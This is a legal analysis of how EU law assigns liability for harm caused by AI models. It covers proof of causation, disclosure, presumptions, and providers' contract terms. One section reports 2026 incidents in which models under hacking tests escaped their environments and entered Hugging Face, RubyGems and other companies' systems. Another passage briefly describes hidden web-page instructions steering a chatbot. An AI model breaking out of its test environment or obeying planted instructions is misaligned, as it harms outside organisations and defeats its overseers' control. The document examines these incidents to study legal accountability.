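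## Proving that the model caused the harm

Even if a court accepts that the model provider is a manufacturer, or that it was careless, the user in Case A still has to prove that the model caused the broken hip. The wellbeing company's software and the user's own decision to fast both came between the model and the injury, and other people hold much of the evidence.

### The links in Case A

| Link | What the user has to show | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
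|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's breach or the defect | The provider released a model that tends to endorse risky diets | Test results, release decisions, complaints from other users | The provider |
| The model's behaviour | This flaw makes the model recommend unsafe fasts | Repeated trials of the same version, with and without a correction | The provider, or an expert with access to that version |
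| The integrator's prompts, fine-tuning and filters | The wellbeing company's additions do not explain the advice by themselves | Standing instructions, any training examples, filter settings | The wellbeing company |
| The output | The chatbot recommended the fast | Chat history, server logs | The user and both companies |
| The user's act | The user fasted because of the advice | Messages, receipts, witnesses | The user |
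| The injury | The fast caused the fainting and the fall | Hospital records, a medical expert's report | The hospital and the user's doctor |

The user can usually prove the last three links. The medical link needs an expert, because medicine for high blood pressure can make people faint even when they are eating normally. Signs of dehydration or low blood sugar in the hospital's tests would suggest that the fast caused the fainting.

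The links inside the software are harder to prove. A language model usually varies its answers to the same question, so repeating the conversation once proves little. An expert would have to repeat it hundreds of times with the same model version, instructions and settings, and the provider may have replaced that version before the case reaches court. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence, but only about high-risk systems. The revised Product Liability Directive gives courts no such power, so the user's lawyer would quickly have to find one in national procedural law.

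### Getting the evidence from the companies

The revised directive does allow courts to order disclosure. Under Article 9 of the consolidated text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. This rule is not limited to high-risk systems, so it covers the wellbeing chatbot. The hospital record and the chat history would probably make the user's claim plausible. (The consolidated text also includes a correction from May 2026, which extends the directive to products released on 9 December 2026 itself and so closes the one-day gap between the old and new directives.)

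The recitals of the *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) add that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could therefore order the provider to tabulate all its test results on dietary advice. It is less clear that a court could order new tests, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal.

Article 9 also applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties, and disclosure before a lawsuit, to national law. If the user sued only the model provider, the wellbeing company could withhold its instructions and filter settings unless national law required it to produce them. The user therefore has a good reason to sue the wellbeing company as well, even though it has hardly any money.

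Defendants can use Article 9 too. The provider could ask for the user's medical records, or for conversations with other chatbots that might show the user was already planning to fast.

### What a court can presume

If the provider does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the injury. Two other presumptions in the same article deal with causation.

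One presumption of causation applies when the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. A user who faints after a chatbot recommends fasting without asking about their medication has a good argument, because fainting is an expected result of that defect. But recital 47 bases the assessment of what is typical primarily on similar cases, and the first people to sue over a new kind of failure will have few to cite. The directive also leaves open whether a defect that the court has only presumed counts as established. It probably should, because a presumption that the defendant fails to rebut has the same effect as proof. If it does, a court could presume a defect because the provider hid its test results, and then presume that the defect caused the harm.

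The other presumption is for complex cases. If the user faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link despite the disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties. The user has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the model works.

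It is uncertain whether the cost of experts counts as an excessive difficulty. Article 10 mentions technical and scientific complexity "in particular", which leaves room for other obstacles. According to a text on the 2022 proposal, circulated by the Council of the EU in 2024, AI's opacity can make proof prohibitively expensive. If testing the model cost €40,000, a user with a claim worth €60,000 could reasonably argue that this was excessive. But if the provider discloses clear test results, the user may no longer face excessive difficulties and would have to prove the causal link in the ordinary way.

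The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, but they cover more of the causal chain than the 2022 proposal's presumption would have. That presumption connected a proven fault only to the system's output, so the user would have had to prove everything that happened afterwards. In product liability, the causal link runs from the defect to the damage, so a single presumption can cover the advice, the fast and the fall. The revised directive also has no counterpart to the 2022 recital that excluded harm from advice a person chose to follow.

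None of this helps people who sue for negligence, who have to rely on national rules of evidence.

### Why a 60% chance may or may not be enough

National courts differ in how certain they must be before they accept a fact. Irish courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the claimant's version only has to be more likely than not. Section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires the judge to be convinced, which means certain enough to silence reasonable doubts, though not absolutely certain.

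Take some invented figures. A model without a certain safeguard is involved in 10 harmful incidents per million conversations, and the same model with the safeguard is involved in 4. Of every 10 incidents without the safeguard, about 4 would have happened anyway. If nothing distinguishes the user's incident from the others, the probability that the missing safeguard caused it is:

(10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60%

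An Irish court could accept this as proof, although judges are sometimes reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone. A German court would normally reject it, because a 40% chance that the user would have been hurt anyway leaves serious doubt. The user could therefore recover €60,000 in Ireland and nothing in Germany on the same evidence.

The probability that the missing safeguard caused a given incident exceeds 50% only if its absence more than doubles the number of incidents. If incidents rise from 4 to 7 per million conversations, the probability is 43%, so the claim would fail in Ireland too, even though the missing safeguard causes three of those seven incidents. To reach 95%, incidents would have to rise from 4 to 80 per million.

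Dutch courts have occasionally awarded part of the damages in such cases. In *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006), a smoker who had worked with asbestos developed lung cancer, and there was a 55% chance that the asbestos had caused it. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted that the employer should pay 55% of the damages. The user in Case A would receive €36,000 under that approach, but the Supreme Court has since told lower courts to use it with restraint.

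The revised Product Liability Directive could change the result in Germany. If proof is excessively difficult, the user only has to show that the defect is a likely cause, and a 60% probability should be enough. Recital 48 justifies this lower requirement partly on the ground that national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so the CJEU may eventually have to decide whether 45% is enough.

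The user may also be able to reach a figure higher than 60%, which is an average over all conversations, most of which have little in common with the user's. With software, an expert can repeat the event, which is impossible with a vaccine or a car crash. Suppose the expert runs the user's conversation 1,000 times without the safeguard and 1,000 times with it, and the chatbot recommends the fast 300 times without it and 15 times with it. The same calculation now gives 95%, which might convince even a German judge. But perhaps only the provider can still run the original version, and only its engineers may know how to add the safeguard.

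### Circumstantial evidence after *Sanofi Pasteur*

Users who cannot repeat the conversation may have to rely on circumstantial evidence. The leading EU case concerns a French man who received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. His symptoms began in August 1999, and doctors later diagnosed multiple sclerosis. He and his family sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, although medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease.

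The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017) held that the 1985 directive allows a national court to infer both the defect and the causal link from "serious, specific and consistent" evidence. A short interval between using the product and falling ill, no personal or family history of the illness, and a significant number of similar reports could together be enough. Accepting only proof from medical research would make some claims impossible and so undermine the directive.

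By the same reasoning, a court could not require the user in Case A to identify the calculations inside the model that produced the advice. The user could point out that they fainted for the first time during the fast, and that the chatbot had given other people similar advice with similar results. Those people's reports would probably be the most persuasive evidence, but the user would need the companies or the authorities to provide them.

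The judgment also protects manufacturers. The court must find that a defect is the most plausible explanation for the harm after considering the manufacturer's evidence, and national law may not treat a fixed set of facts as automatic proof. The full French text, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2017), extends this ban to automatic presumptions that the manufacturer could rebut. It also notes that French courts had repeatedly reached opposite conclusions in very similar vaccine cases, so circumstantial evidence does not make results predictable.

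Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls the judgment a precursor of the revised directive's presumptions. Those presumptions go further, because *Sanofi Pasteur* only allows a court to infer a defect or causal link, while Article 10 requires the court to presume one when the conditions are met. The judgment will remain important for products released under the 1985 directive and for claimants who cannot meet those conditions.

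Four months later, the Cour de cassation (2017), France's highest civil court, decided a similar claim by a nurse who had received 13 injections. An earlier ruling had already settled that the vaccines caused her multiple sclerosis, but she lost because she had not proved that they were defective. The appeal court had reasoned, for example, that the large number of injections concerned how doctors had used the vaccine, and the Cour de cassation upheld its decision. The user in Case A faces the same risk, since proving that the advice led to the fall does not prove that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

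### *Boston Scientific* and a flaw in every copy

The CJEU's 2015 judgment in *Boston Scientific* made it easier to prove a defect in one product by pointing to others like it. The case concerned pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from groups with a significantly higher failure rate than normal. According to In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*, the court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a national court may classify any one of them as defective without proof that that one is faulty.

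How far this extends is doubtful. The court relied on the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *Don't skip a beat*). Arnold & Porter's *Recent Developments in European Product Liability* (2017) found it unclear whether the judgment applies beyond implanted devices. The production-series rule in recital 30 of the revised directive gives life-sustaining medical devices as its example of products with especially high safety expectations. A wellbeing chatbot is very different from a pacemaker, but a model that calculates insulin doses might be similar enough for the same reasoning to apply.

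Claimants may need *Boston Scientific* less often in cases about models, because every copy of a model version contains the same flaw, whereas only some of the pacemakers would have failed. The judgment could still help if the provider was testing two closely related versions on different customers and nobody recorded which one answered the user. If both versions belong to a series with the same potential defect, the user might not have to identify which one answered.

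The claimant still has to show that the defect caused the damage, as Michelmores' *What constitutes defective product* points out, and neither the judgment nor the identical copies prove this. In *Boston Scientific*, the claimed damage was the cost of operations to replace the suspect devices, so the link to the potential defect was clear. A chatbot user has to show that the shared flaw affected one particular conversation, even though the same model may have given thousands of other people sensible advice.

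### When someone else contributed to the harm

Under Article 13 of the revised directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person if a defect in the product also caused the damage. But the injured person first has to show that a defect in the model was a cause.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert tests the effect of the instruction to be warm and encouraging. The original model recommends the fast in 1% of trials without the instruction and 30% with it. A corrected model recommends it in 1% of trials with the instruction. Removing either the flaw or the instruction cuts the rate from 30% to 1%, so both are causes, and the provider cannot escape liability just by blaming the wellbeing company. If the corrected model also recommended the fast in 30% of trials with the instruction, the flaw would have made no difference, and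 the claim against the provider would probably fail.

Fine-tuning complicates the comparison because it changes the model. An expert would need both the original and the fine-tuned version. If only the fine-tuned version recommends the fast, the integrator's training is the more likely cause, regardless of who counts as the manufacturer after the change. The user could reply that a model was unsafe from the start if a few hundred harmless training examples can remove its safeguards. This argument is convincing if the provider offered fine-tuning as a feature and could have tested its effects, but weak if the integrator trained the model on dangerous diet plans.

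Recital 55 applies the rule on third parties to attackers who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page, and the chatbot recommends the fast after reading them. The attack would not reduce the provider's liability if the model was easier to manipulate than the public is entitled to expect. But a user who deliberately tricks the chatbot into giving dangerous advice and then follows it could lose some or all of their compensation.

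Causation is harder to prove when someone uses a model to harm others. If a criminal uses it to write software that deletes strangers' family photographs, the provider will argue that the criminal could have got the same help from another model or a search engine. A victim would need evidence that the provider's model made a difference, such as the criminal's failed attempts with other tools. In a negligence claim, a national court might also decide that the deliberate crime broke the chain of causation, unless the provider had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of misuse.

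### When several models could have produced the answer

Some products use models from several companies and send each question to whichever is cheapest or quickest. The integrator's logs should show which model answered. If the integrator kept no logs, an expert could repeat the conversation with each model. If only one recommends the fast, that model probably gave the original advice.

If two providers' models recommend the harmful action equally often, the user can show that one of the providers is responsible but not which one. The probability for each is 50%, which is not enough even in Ireland, where the user must show a probability above 50%. Article 12 of the revised directive makes companies jointly liable if each is liable for the same damage, but it does not help the user prove that either company is liable. The 2022 proposal would also have left claims against several wrongdoers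 to national law.

Section 830 of the German Civil Code and Article 6:99 of the Dutch Civil Code can make each possible wrongdoer liable when any of them could have caused the damage. The Dutch Supreme Court applied the Dutch rule in 1992 to manufacturers of DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. The daughters could claim their full damages from any manufacturer that had wrongfully marketed the drug, without proving whose pills their mothers had taken. A court might treat two AI providers the same way if both had released models with the same flaw, but not a provider whose model gave safe answers in testing.

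### Where a claim against the provider is most likely to fail

The claim is most likely to fail when the user tries to prove that the provider's conduct led to the output, because the user has to separate the model's contribution from the integrator's. No EU presumption helps the user prove this in a negligence claim. If the provider was at fault for not warning the wellbeing company, for example, the user has to show that the company would have acted on a warning. The company's managers may well testify that they would have changed the instructions, but they have an obvious interest in shifting the blame.

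In a product liability claim, the difficulty is proving that the model was defective, not just the chatbot built on it. Article 10 allows the court to presume that a "product" was defective and that its defect caused the damage. If the product is the chatbot, these presumptions may be enough to win against the wellbeing company. But the manufacturer of a component, such as the model, is liable only if the component was defective and made the whole product defective, and Article 10 does not expressly allow the court to presume that. If the wellbeing company withheld its logs, for instance, the court could presume that the chatbot was defective without learning anything about the model.

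The user would therefore do better to argue that the model is itself a product, so that the presumptions apply to it directly. If the court disagrees and the provider's documents are inconclusive, the user may win against the wellbeing company, which cannot pay, but lose against the provider.

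## Contracts that move the cost between companies

Suppose the user in Case A can prove a claim against both the wellbeing company and the model provider. The contract between the two companies, which the provider wrote, cannot stop the user from suing the provider, but it can largely determine which company bears the cost afterwards.

### What the user can claim and how the companies share it

Article 15 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. Article 15 does not apply to negligence claims, but the result is usually the same, because a contract between two companies does not bind a user who never agreed to it. The wellbeing company could try to protect its supplier through its own terms for users, but EU consumer law lists terms that exclude liability for personal injury among those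 that may be unfair.

If both companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. The user can demand the full amount from either company but can't collect it twice. If the wellbeing company goes bankrupt, the provider owes whatever is still unpaid, not just its own share.

A company that has compensated the user can then try to recover part of the money from the other company (recourse). Article 14 leaves the details to national law. Section 426 of the German Civil Code starts from equal shares, which courts adjust according to how much each company contributed to the damage. Irish courts divide the cost in the way they find just and equitable given each company's fault.

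An integrator seeking recourse also has to show that the model was defective or the provider careless. It is unclear whether the integrator can use the directive's presumptions to do this, because they exist to help injured people. Article 5 allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's right, and in Germany a company that pays more than its share takes over that right. A German integrator can therefore reasonably argue that the presumptions come with the right.

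### The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading model providers, supply EU business customers through Irish subsidiaries on standard terms. The table compares OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement with Anthropic's June 2025 *Commercial Terms of Service*. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the cost of a third party's claim against the other.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
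|---|---|---|
| Cap on each party's liability | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's fees | Indemnities |
| Claims the provider covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Claims the integrator covers | Claims related to its application, its inputs and outputs, or use that breaches the agreement | Claims related to its own or its users' inputs, or to prohibited uses |
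| Law and disputes | Irish law; arbitration remotely, in San Francisco or at an agreed place | Irish law; arbitration in Dublin |

Anthropic was still using these terms in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. OpenAI's terms dated 1 January 2026 keep the 12-month cap, mandatory arbitration and the intellectual property indemnity, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

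Neither provider promises to cover a claim for personal injury, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement shifts such claims to the integrator. The wellbeing chatbot is a customer application, so if the user sued OpenAI, the wellbeing company would have to cover the damages and reasonable legal fees. The clause makes no exception for a flaw in the model itself. The agreement's liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so there is no limit on what the company could owe OpenAI, while its own claim against OpenAI is normally limited to a year's fees.

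Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but its reach is uncertain. "Inputs" include everything that the integrator and its users send to the model, so Anthropic could argue that the user's claim relates to the standing instruction to be encouraging. That reading would cover almost any claim about an answer, because every answer responds to an input. The integrator could reply that the clause is meant for inputs that are themselves unlawful, such as stolen personal data. The indemnity also does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the contract. This exception could be decisive if Anthropic had failed to give the integrator the information required by Article 53 of the AI Act.

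The two caps also differ in scope. OpenAI limits liability "under the Agreement", so an integrator could argue that the cap doesn't apply to a right of recourse that comes from legislation. Anthropic's cap leaves less room for that argument because it covers damages related to its terms in any form of action, expressly including "strict product liability". Both contracts also exclude indirect losses, and a provider might claim that compensation paid to a user is an indirect loss. In Case A, the wellbeing company's best answer to OpenAI's cap would be that releasing a model with a known dangerous flaw was grossly negligent.

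Rules on permitted uses can weaken the integrator's position further. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, take precedence over the main agreement and state that its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". A chatbot that recommends a fast to someone who feels sluggish might count as such a use, even if the integrator never marketed it as a medical product. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer that uses the service in a prohibited way also loses its protection against claims for indirect losses.

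Anthropic requires integrators to tell users to check factual statements in the model's answers before relying on them. The wellbeing company's notice that the chatbot is not a doctor may not meet this requirement. But breaching the requirement does not trigger the indemnity, so the cap should still limit what the company owes for the breach.

### The waiver for small software makers

Under Article 12(2) of the revised directive, a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product has no right of recourse against that company if the manufacturer agreed by contract to waive the right and the software company was a micro or small enterprise. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a small laboratory owned by a technology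 group would not qualify. The software company's size is assessed when the software reaches the market, so later growth does not affect the waiver.

The rule would suit a five-person company that sells a speech recognition component to a carmaker. Without a waiver, one serious accident could bankrupt the supplier, while the carmaker can insure itself and has to compensate the victim anyway.

In Case A, the waiver protects neither company. The wellbeing company has nine employees, but it makes the finished product, and the waiver protects only makers of components. The model provider makes the component but is far too large to qualify.

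An integrator would have only a weak argument that lawmakers, by expressly allowing waivers of recourse in favour of small suppliers, meant to forbid them for large ones. The directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law and does not declare any other waiver void. Bertuzzi reported in 2024 that model providers could ask their customers for waivers, and that small businesses might often end up paying for a large supplier's defect. The liability caps and indemnities in providers' standard terms can have much the same effect.

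### Limits on unfair terms between businesses

German law protects businesses as well as consumers against unfair standard terms. Under section 307 of the German Civil Code, a standard term is invalid if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith. Courts apply this strictly even between companies, and generally do not let a company use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, or to limit liability for breaching an essential duty to less than the typical, foreseeable loss. They are also suspicious of terms that make a customer pay for damage regardless of fault, as OpenAI's indemnity does. If a term is invalid, the court normally removes it entirely instead of reducing it to what the law allows, so a provider that limits its liability too much could end up with no cap.

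A German integrator may still not benefit from these rules, because both providers' terms choose Irish law. EU law lets businesses choose the law that governs their contract. They cannot use that choice to avoid Germany's mandatory rules if everything about the contract is connected with Germany, but a contract with an Irish subsidiary has a real connection with Ireland. Irish law protects businesses against unfair terms much less than it protects consumers. The integrator would also have to make its case to an arbitrator, whose decision courts can review only on narrow grounds.

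(The choice of Irish law does not necessarily settle everything. Under EU rules on non-contractual claims, the law that governs a company's liability to the victim also governs its recourse against others who are liable. German law could therefore give the integrator a right of recourse, and Irish law could decide whether the contract validly limits it.)

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It does not regulate liability caps or indemnities, and the wellbeing chatbot is not a high-risk system anyway. In 2023, Parliament proposed an article that would have made unfair terms non-binding when suppliers of components for high-risk systems imposed them on small companies, but the final Act does not contain it.

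### The 2024 study's rules on recourse

Hacker's study for Parliament proposed giving the directive its own rules on how liable companies share the cost. According to LexBlog, lawmakers could have adopted either or both of two measures:

1. a presumption that every liable company in the supply chain bears an equal share
2. a ban on contract terms that waive or significantly modify a downstream company's right of recourse against an upstream one

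Inside Privacy also lists exempting small and medium-sized companies from liability as an option. An exemption would have protected the wellbeing company but left the user with nobody to sue if the claim against the provider failed. According to Linklaters, the study also recommended that the Commission draft model contract terms on AI liability, as the EU's Data Act requires it to do for data sharing.

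Under the presumption of equal shares, a small integrator would not have had to prove how much the model contributed to the damage, which is difficult without the provider's documents. The presumption would have changed little in Germany, where equal shares are already the starting point. Equal shares can also be unfair, because a company that only added a chat window would start with the same share as the company that trained the model and would need evidence to reduce it.

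The ban is the more controversial measure because it interferes with freedom of contract. Companies can decide for themselves which of them is better placed to carry a risk and set the price accordingly. A provider that sells access for €50,000 a year may not want to accept millions in possible liability for a product it did not design and cannot inspect. If the law prevented it from limiting that liability, it might raise prices, require customers to buy insurance, or stop selling to small companies.

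*Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, warned that insurers too may be unable to tell which part of a supply chain carries the greatest product liability risk. It cited a rough Commission estimate that the product liability reform would raise companies' liability premiums by 25% on average. That estimate covers the whole reform, whereas a ban on waivers would mainly move costs between companies.

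The reply is that small integrators accept standard terms online rather than negotiate, and choosing another leading provider may not help them if its terms are similar. A customer with more bargaining power can get better terms. In the version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, the customer no longer indemnifies OpenAI, and the liability cap does not apply to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Bargaining power only partly explains these changes, because US law generally prevents federal agencies from accepting open-ended indemnities. The provider also knows more than the integrator about the model's flaws, can correct them for every customer at once, and can spread the cost of insurance over all its customers.

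This reply is convincing for a nine-person company. It is much weaker for a bank or a carmaker with its own legal department, which might accept more risk for a lower price. A ban limited to non-negotiated terms imposed on small companies would answer much of the objection. The Data Act provides a precedent, as it makes certain unfair terms about data non-binding if one company imposed them on another.

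### Case A with €2 million in damages

Suppose the user's fall causes a permanent brain injury and the damages are €2 million instead of €60,000. The wellbeing company has €300,000 in assets, no insurance and no other debts. It paid the provider €50,000 in the past year, so the cap is €50,000. Both companies are liable, and national law would divide the cost equally, at €1 million each. These figures are invented, and the example ignores interest and legal costs. It also assumes that the cap applies to recourse, and that the study's ban would void both the cap on the integrator's claim and any indemnity that cancels out that claim.

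| | Without the study's rules | With the study's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The user sues the provider, and the integrator owes it an unlimited indemnity | The user receives €2 million. The provider bears €1.7 million and the integrator €300,000. | The result is the same. |
| The user sues the provider, no indemnity applies, and the cap limits both companies' claims | The user receives €2 million. The provider bears €1.95 million and the integrator €50,000. | The result is the same, if the ban protects only downstream companies. |
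| The user sues only the integrator | The user receives up to €350,000: €300,000 from the integrator's assets and €50,000 through its claim against the provider. | The user receives up to €1.3 million: €300,000 from the integrator's assets and €1 million through its claim against the provider. |

In the first situation, the provider pays the user and then demands the full €2 million from the wellbeing company, which goes bankrupt after paying €300,000. Under the study's rules, the provider could demand only €1 million, but the company would still go bankrupt after paying €300,000. The second situation is better for the company because the cap also limits what the provider can recover from it.

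The study's rules would help the user most in the third situation, for example if the user does not know whose model the chatbot runs on. The wellbeing company cannot pay the judgment, but in some countries, including Germany, it can demand that the provider contribute its share before the company has paid its own. The cap reduces that claim from €1 million to €50,000. Even without the cap, the user might not receive the whole amount, because other creditors could claim some of it in a bankruptcy. The user would still do better by suing the provider directly, which would bring the full €2 million under either set of rules.

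The study's rules make more difference to an integrator that can afford to pay. If the wellbeing company had €3 million in assets and paid the user the full €2 million, it could recover only €50,000 under the cap and would bear the other €1.95 million. Under the study's rules it would recover €1 million, leaving each company to bear half.

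## Harm done while a model is being tested or used internally

In Case B, a model escapes from a test and deletes a wholesaler's order records. The provider's contracts with its customers matter little here, because there is no integrator and the wholesaler never accepted anyone's terms. The difficulty is finding a law that makes the provider liable for a model it has not released.

### The incidents disclosed in 2026

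OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed in 2026 that models under test had entered other organisations' computer systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI later described as "never intended for public release" and took out of use. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. The models also accessed accounts on four other services. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it was tightening its controls even though this would slow its research.

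In September, OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The site's operator stopped accepting new registrations for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. This is the closest real parallel to Case B, because the known harm is interrupted business and clean-up work.

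After the Hugging Face announcement, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. It considered what happened more an operational failure than a failure to align the models.

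Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said it had contacted the companies and that the model had stopped once it recognised the systems as real. It also said the companies had suffered no damage (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*). If that is right, the companies have little to claim, except perhaps the cost of checking their systems.

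### Two obstacles in product liability law

The wholesaler in Case B cannot use the revised Product Liability Directive, because it is a company with business losses.

If the model deleted an employee's family photographs from the wholesaler's computers, the employee would avoid that obstacle but face another. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A test on servers in California does not meet that definition. A test on EU servers comes closer, since the provider tests models in order to sell them, but a court would probably not treat testing an unfinished product as putting it into service.

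The CJEU considered a similar defence under the 1985 directive in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had prepared a fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and a defect in the fluid made the kidney unusable. The hospital argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because it had made and used it in-house. The court rejected this argument because the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient. But it added that the directive does not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use before the manufacturing process is complete, which describes Case B fairly well.

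*Veedfald* is more helpful to people harmed by a model that the provider uses internally as a finished tool. Suppose a provider in the EU uses an unreleased model to answer its customers' support requests, and the model deletes a customer's private files. The provider is using the model commercially, so it should not escape liability just because it never sold the model.

In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel asked whether it is enough for a provider to say that it did not want the model to escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent this. The Article 11 defence depends on whether the provider released the model or put it into use, not on what precautions it took. Those precautions matter in a negligence claim, which is the wholesaler's main option.

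### What the wholesaler has to prove

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects property but not purely financial interests, so the wholesaler must show that its losses resulted from property damage. It probably can if the order records were on its own disks. Appeal courts in Karlsruhe (1995) and Oldenburg (2011) treated deleting data as damage to the disk, and owners can claim profits lost because of property damage.

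If the records were on a cloud company's disks, the wholesaler did not own the damaged property. It could rely instead on its right to run an established business, but German courts protect that right only against interference aimed at the business itself. In 1958, the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim by a company that had to stop operating because a contractor cut a power cable. Breaking into a company's own systems is a more direct interference than cutting a cable outside, although the provider would reply that it never aimed at the wholesaler.

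The wholesaler also has to prove carelessness. A model is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, so the court would look at the people who designed and supervised the test. Anthropic named several precautions that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it. A judge could use that list as evidence of what a careful provider does. After the disclosures of July 2026, a provider would also find it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. That argument was easier to make in April, although Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

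French law is more favourable to the wholesaler. Articles 1240 and 1241 of the Civil Code also cover purely financial loss, so it does not matter who owned the disks.

The wholesaler could also try Article 1242, which makes people liable without fault for damage caused by things in their custody. It is unsettled whether software counts as such a thing. The provider could cite *Franck* (1941), in which the Cour de cassation held that the owner of a stolen car no longer had custody of it when the thief hit someone, because the owner had lost its use, direction and control. But nobody stole the model in Case B, and if it was still running on the provider's computers, the provider could have switched it off.

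In either country, the wholesaler can claim lost profit but not lost turnover. Suppose, with invented figures, that €2.5 million of its €3 million loss is missed sales and the rest is repairs. If it would have kept 20% of those sales after paying for the goods and other costs it avoided, the claim is:

€2.5 million × 20% + €0.5 million = €1 million

The provider could also argue that the wholesaler had been careless. If a normal backup would have let the warehouse reopen after one day instead of four, a court could reduce the compensation.

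### Why causation is easier than in Case A

In Case B, the model itself deleted the records, whereas in Case A an integrator's instructions and a user's decision came between the model and the injury. The wholesaler should be able to tell from its logs which commands deleted the records, and the provider should be able to tell from its own logs whether its model sent them. Providers can keep very detailed records. Anthropic, for example, was able to identify the six test runs in which its models had entered outside systems and to read the reasoning the models had written down.

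The wholesaler still depends on the provider for much of this evidence, and may not know whose model was responsible. Anthropic's models entered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

The 2022 proposal would not have given the wholesaler a right to see the logs, because the model was not a high-risk system. National law offers some help. In Germany, a defendant company that alone knows the facts cannot deny the claim without explaining what happened. The Federal Court of Justice applied this rule against Volkswagen in 2020, in a case about its emissions software. German courts do not, however, order a general search of a defendant's files. In France, Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to order that evidence be preserved or produced before a lawsuit begins.

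An outside tester can complicate the claim. If a contractor had run the test in Case B, the provider might blame the contractor for leaving the internet connection open. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so it may be hard to tell whose mistake it was. The provider would still have to choose and supervise its contractor carefully, and the wholesaler could sue both.

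### Suing a developer in the United States

In Case B, the provider is in another EU country. Under the EU's Brussels I Regulation, the wholesaler could sue either in the provider's home country or in the country where the damage occurred. If the provider is American, national law largely determines where the wholesaler can sue. Section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure allows a tort claim where the claimant's property was damaged. Article 14 of the French Civil Code more broadly lets French claimants, including companies, sue foreign defendants in France.

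The wholesaler might prefer to sue the provider's Irish subsidiary, which is easier to bring before an EU court. But if the parent company ran the test, the subsidiary probably did nothing wrong.

The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law applies, even if the defendant is American. Under the general rule in Article 4, it is the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, regardless of where the test took place or where later financial losses were felt. If a model deleted records that a German wholesaler kept on a server in Ireland, the provider could argue that Irish law applies, because the deletion happened there and the lost sales in Germany were only a consequence. It is still uncertain where damage to data occurs for legal purposes.

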